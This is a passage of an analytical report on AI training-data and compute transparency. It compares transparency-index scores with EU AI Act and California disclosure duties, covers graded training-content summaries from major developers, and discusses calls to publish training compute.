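These pressures affect the whole industry, yet upstream scores run from 0 to 34. Wan and colleagues conclude that each company's own choices explain much of the variation. As evidence, they note that even without IBM, Midjourney and Mistral, one company scores 0% and another at least 90% in every large upstream group.

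Their published scores support this for data acquisition and compute. AI21 Labs earned 92% on data acquisition and Writer earned 100% on compute, while other companies earned nothing. On data properties, however, the highest score excluding IBM is Writer's 40%. Nearly all the companies say little about what their data contains, which looks more like the result of a shared incentive than of separate choices.

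Some companies also have less to lose from disclosure than others. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell to businesses that may value openness, and none of them is competing to build the most capable model. Google might lose more by disclosing the same information.

### What the EU and California require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Nine days earlier, the European Commission published a template for the summary, which it calls a "common minimal baseline", in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

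Enforcement for general-purpose models began a year later, on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the main delay was for high-risk AI systems, *The National Law Review* reported that month. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, writes that the Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

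California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets.

**Data questions in the index and the two laws (comparison made for this reference)**

| Topic in the index | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Web crawling | Crawler names, collection period and the most heavily used web domains | Collection period |
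| Data from the company's products | Whether used, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal or aggregated consumer information |
| Licensed data | Whether the company has licences, but not what it pays | Whether the company bought or licensed any data |
| Human-made data: sources, instructions, pay | At most a general description under "other sources" | No specific field |
| Synthetic data | Whether used, and which models generated it | Whether used |
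| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the company cleaned or modified the data, and why |
| Size | A broad band for each type of data | A general range |
| Languages | A description, without shares | No specific field |
| Subjects | Types of content, without shares | Types of data |
| Outside access and replicability | No field | No field |

The EU template is stricter about web crawling than the index, because it requires companies to list the domains that supplied the most content. A builder could use a company's list to decide which sites to crawl, though the list wouldn't show how much text the company kept from each.

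The template is much looser about size. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing broad ranges over the precise figures the group had proposed. The top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it would include IBM's 12 trillion, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion and the roughly 36 trillion estimated for Alibaba's Qwen3. A rival deciding how much text to buy or collect would learn almost nothing from knowing that a model falls in that range.

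The Commission kept the template general partly on purpose. ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* explains that the Commission took account of companies' need to protect trade secrets. The main intended readers are people with rights in the data, such as authors and website owners, who need to know whether a company used their work but not what learning rate it used.

Another part of the AI Act requires most providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including their training methods, the reasons for key design choices, and the compute and energy they used. This documentation comes much closer to practical training knowledge, but the public can't read it.

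California's SB 53 leaves out training methods for a different reason: it deals with catastrophic risk from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit such risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They don't have to disclose their data mixture, training settings or exact compute, and they may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

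Some of the index's researchers are sceptical of data disclosure rules in general. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), which Klyman and Bommasani co-wrote, argues that current policies often miss their own aims. Those aims never included helping a rival build a model, so even full compliance would do little for someone trying to build one.

### The summaries companies have published

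Large developers mostly waited for enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, Tech Policy Press reported that month in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

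By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 public summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. Some of the increase comes from new models and longer searching, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines also contributed a lot.

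The lab grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which follows the law's purpose of informing people and helping them exercise their rights. The grades therefore don't measure how useful a summary is to a model builder.

**Upstream scores and later EU summaries (compiled for this reference)**

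| Company | Upstream points, 2025 index | Model in the EU list | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34 | Granite 4.2 | None found | None found |
| Writer | 23 or 24 | Palmyra X6 | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | 11 | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Google | 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Meta | 7 | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Amazon | 6 | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
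| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | 1 | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral | 0 | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Midjourney | 0 | Image and video models | D | D+ |

The lab found no summary from IBM or Writer, the two companies with the most upstream points, while Mistral has several summaries and no upstream points. Among the nine companies with grades, DeepSeek had the most upstream points and now has one of the lowest grades. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and IBM or Writer may have published one somewhere obscure. The index and the law also cover different models. Still, the table shows how differently companies respond to a voluntary questionnaire and a legal duty.

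The best grades mostly go to small or open projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. Nvidia's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models got a B for transparency, a higher grade than any company in the table received.

A builder can learn little from some of the fields in OpenAI's summaries. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before enforcement, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. Both state that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. That is more than OpenAI disclosed about o3, for which it earned no point on dependencies. A rival can infer that OpenAI didn't simply continue training an old model, but the new models could still have learned from text that older models wrote.

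Both summaries also cover all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so an outsider may not be able to find out what changed between the first release and an update a few months later. Updates often come from new post-training, and much of the hard-won knowledge is now about post-training.

A complete summary mainly lists some datasets, the most heavily crawled websites, the models that wrote synthetic text, and the date when collection stopped. It doesn't include quantities precise enough to copy or instructions for training. A team building a model could use it to check for obvious sources they had missed, but they would save far more work by downloading an open project's data and code.

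### The call to publish training compute

Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires a company to make its compute public. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 7 December 2026) calls on companies to publish this figure for every model. The three, who write for the research website Our World in Data, argue that companies already have the figures and could release them immediately. They also quote the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promising more openness.

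Their case depends on distinguishing compute from know-how, meaning better ways to design and train models. Compute has physical limits, because chip factories, power plants and data centres take years to build. Know-how has fewer such limits, so progress that depends mainly on it could continue very quickly. Without compute figures, the public can't tell how much each contributes to progress.

Outside estimates of training compute are a poor substitute for developers' own figures. Some could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more, and the site's chart leaves out about half of all notable models because nobody has been able to estimate their compute. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that none of the leading models has a compute figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate.

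An error of that size can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two models get the same test scores, and the best estimates put the second one's compute at a tenth of the first one's. The second company seems to have much better methods. But if the ratio could be off by a factor of 30 either way, the second model may have used anything from 1/300 of the first one's compute to three times as much (calculation made for this reference), so either company could be the more efficient one.

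With accurate figures, the comparison becomes simple. For two models of equal capability:

relative efficiency of the second = C₁ / C₂

If the first model took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the second took 2 × 10²⁶, the second company trained three times as efficiently. This difference would be better evidence of the size of a knowledge gap than any score on the index, because it reflects what the missing knowledge can do. It would also make the compute indicator more important than its single point suggests.

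The ratio can mislead, however. A model distilled from a stronger one looks efficient because its figure leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Counting only the final run also leaves out failed experiments, and a model can score higher because it spends longer on each answer. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's post, objected that companies count operations in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google helped to found, has published a method for counting them, and Google said in its disclosures to the index that it endorses this method. The lack of a common standard therefore seems less of an obstacle than companies' unwillingness to use one.

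Anthropic earned no compute points in the 2025 index. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements for AI labs to report, including how they allocate their compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own figures. This is a partial disclosure, because how a company divides its compute doesn't reveal how much it used to train a particular model.

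Google told the index team that compute is an increasingly flawed guide to a model's capabilities because methods keep getting more efficient. Bachler and two co-authors see this as a reason to publish compute figures, because they want to measure the gap between compute and capability. Competitors could measure it too. If a laboratory learned that a rival had matched its model with a third of the compute, it would know that a much better method exists and might put more people to work on finding it. It would still have to discover whether the savings came from the data, the architecture or the training itself.
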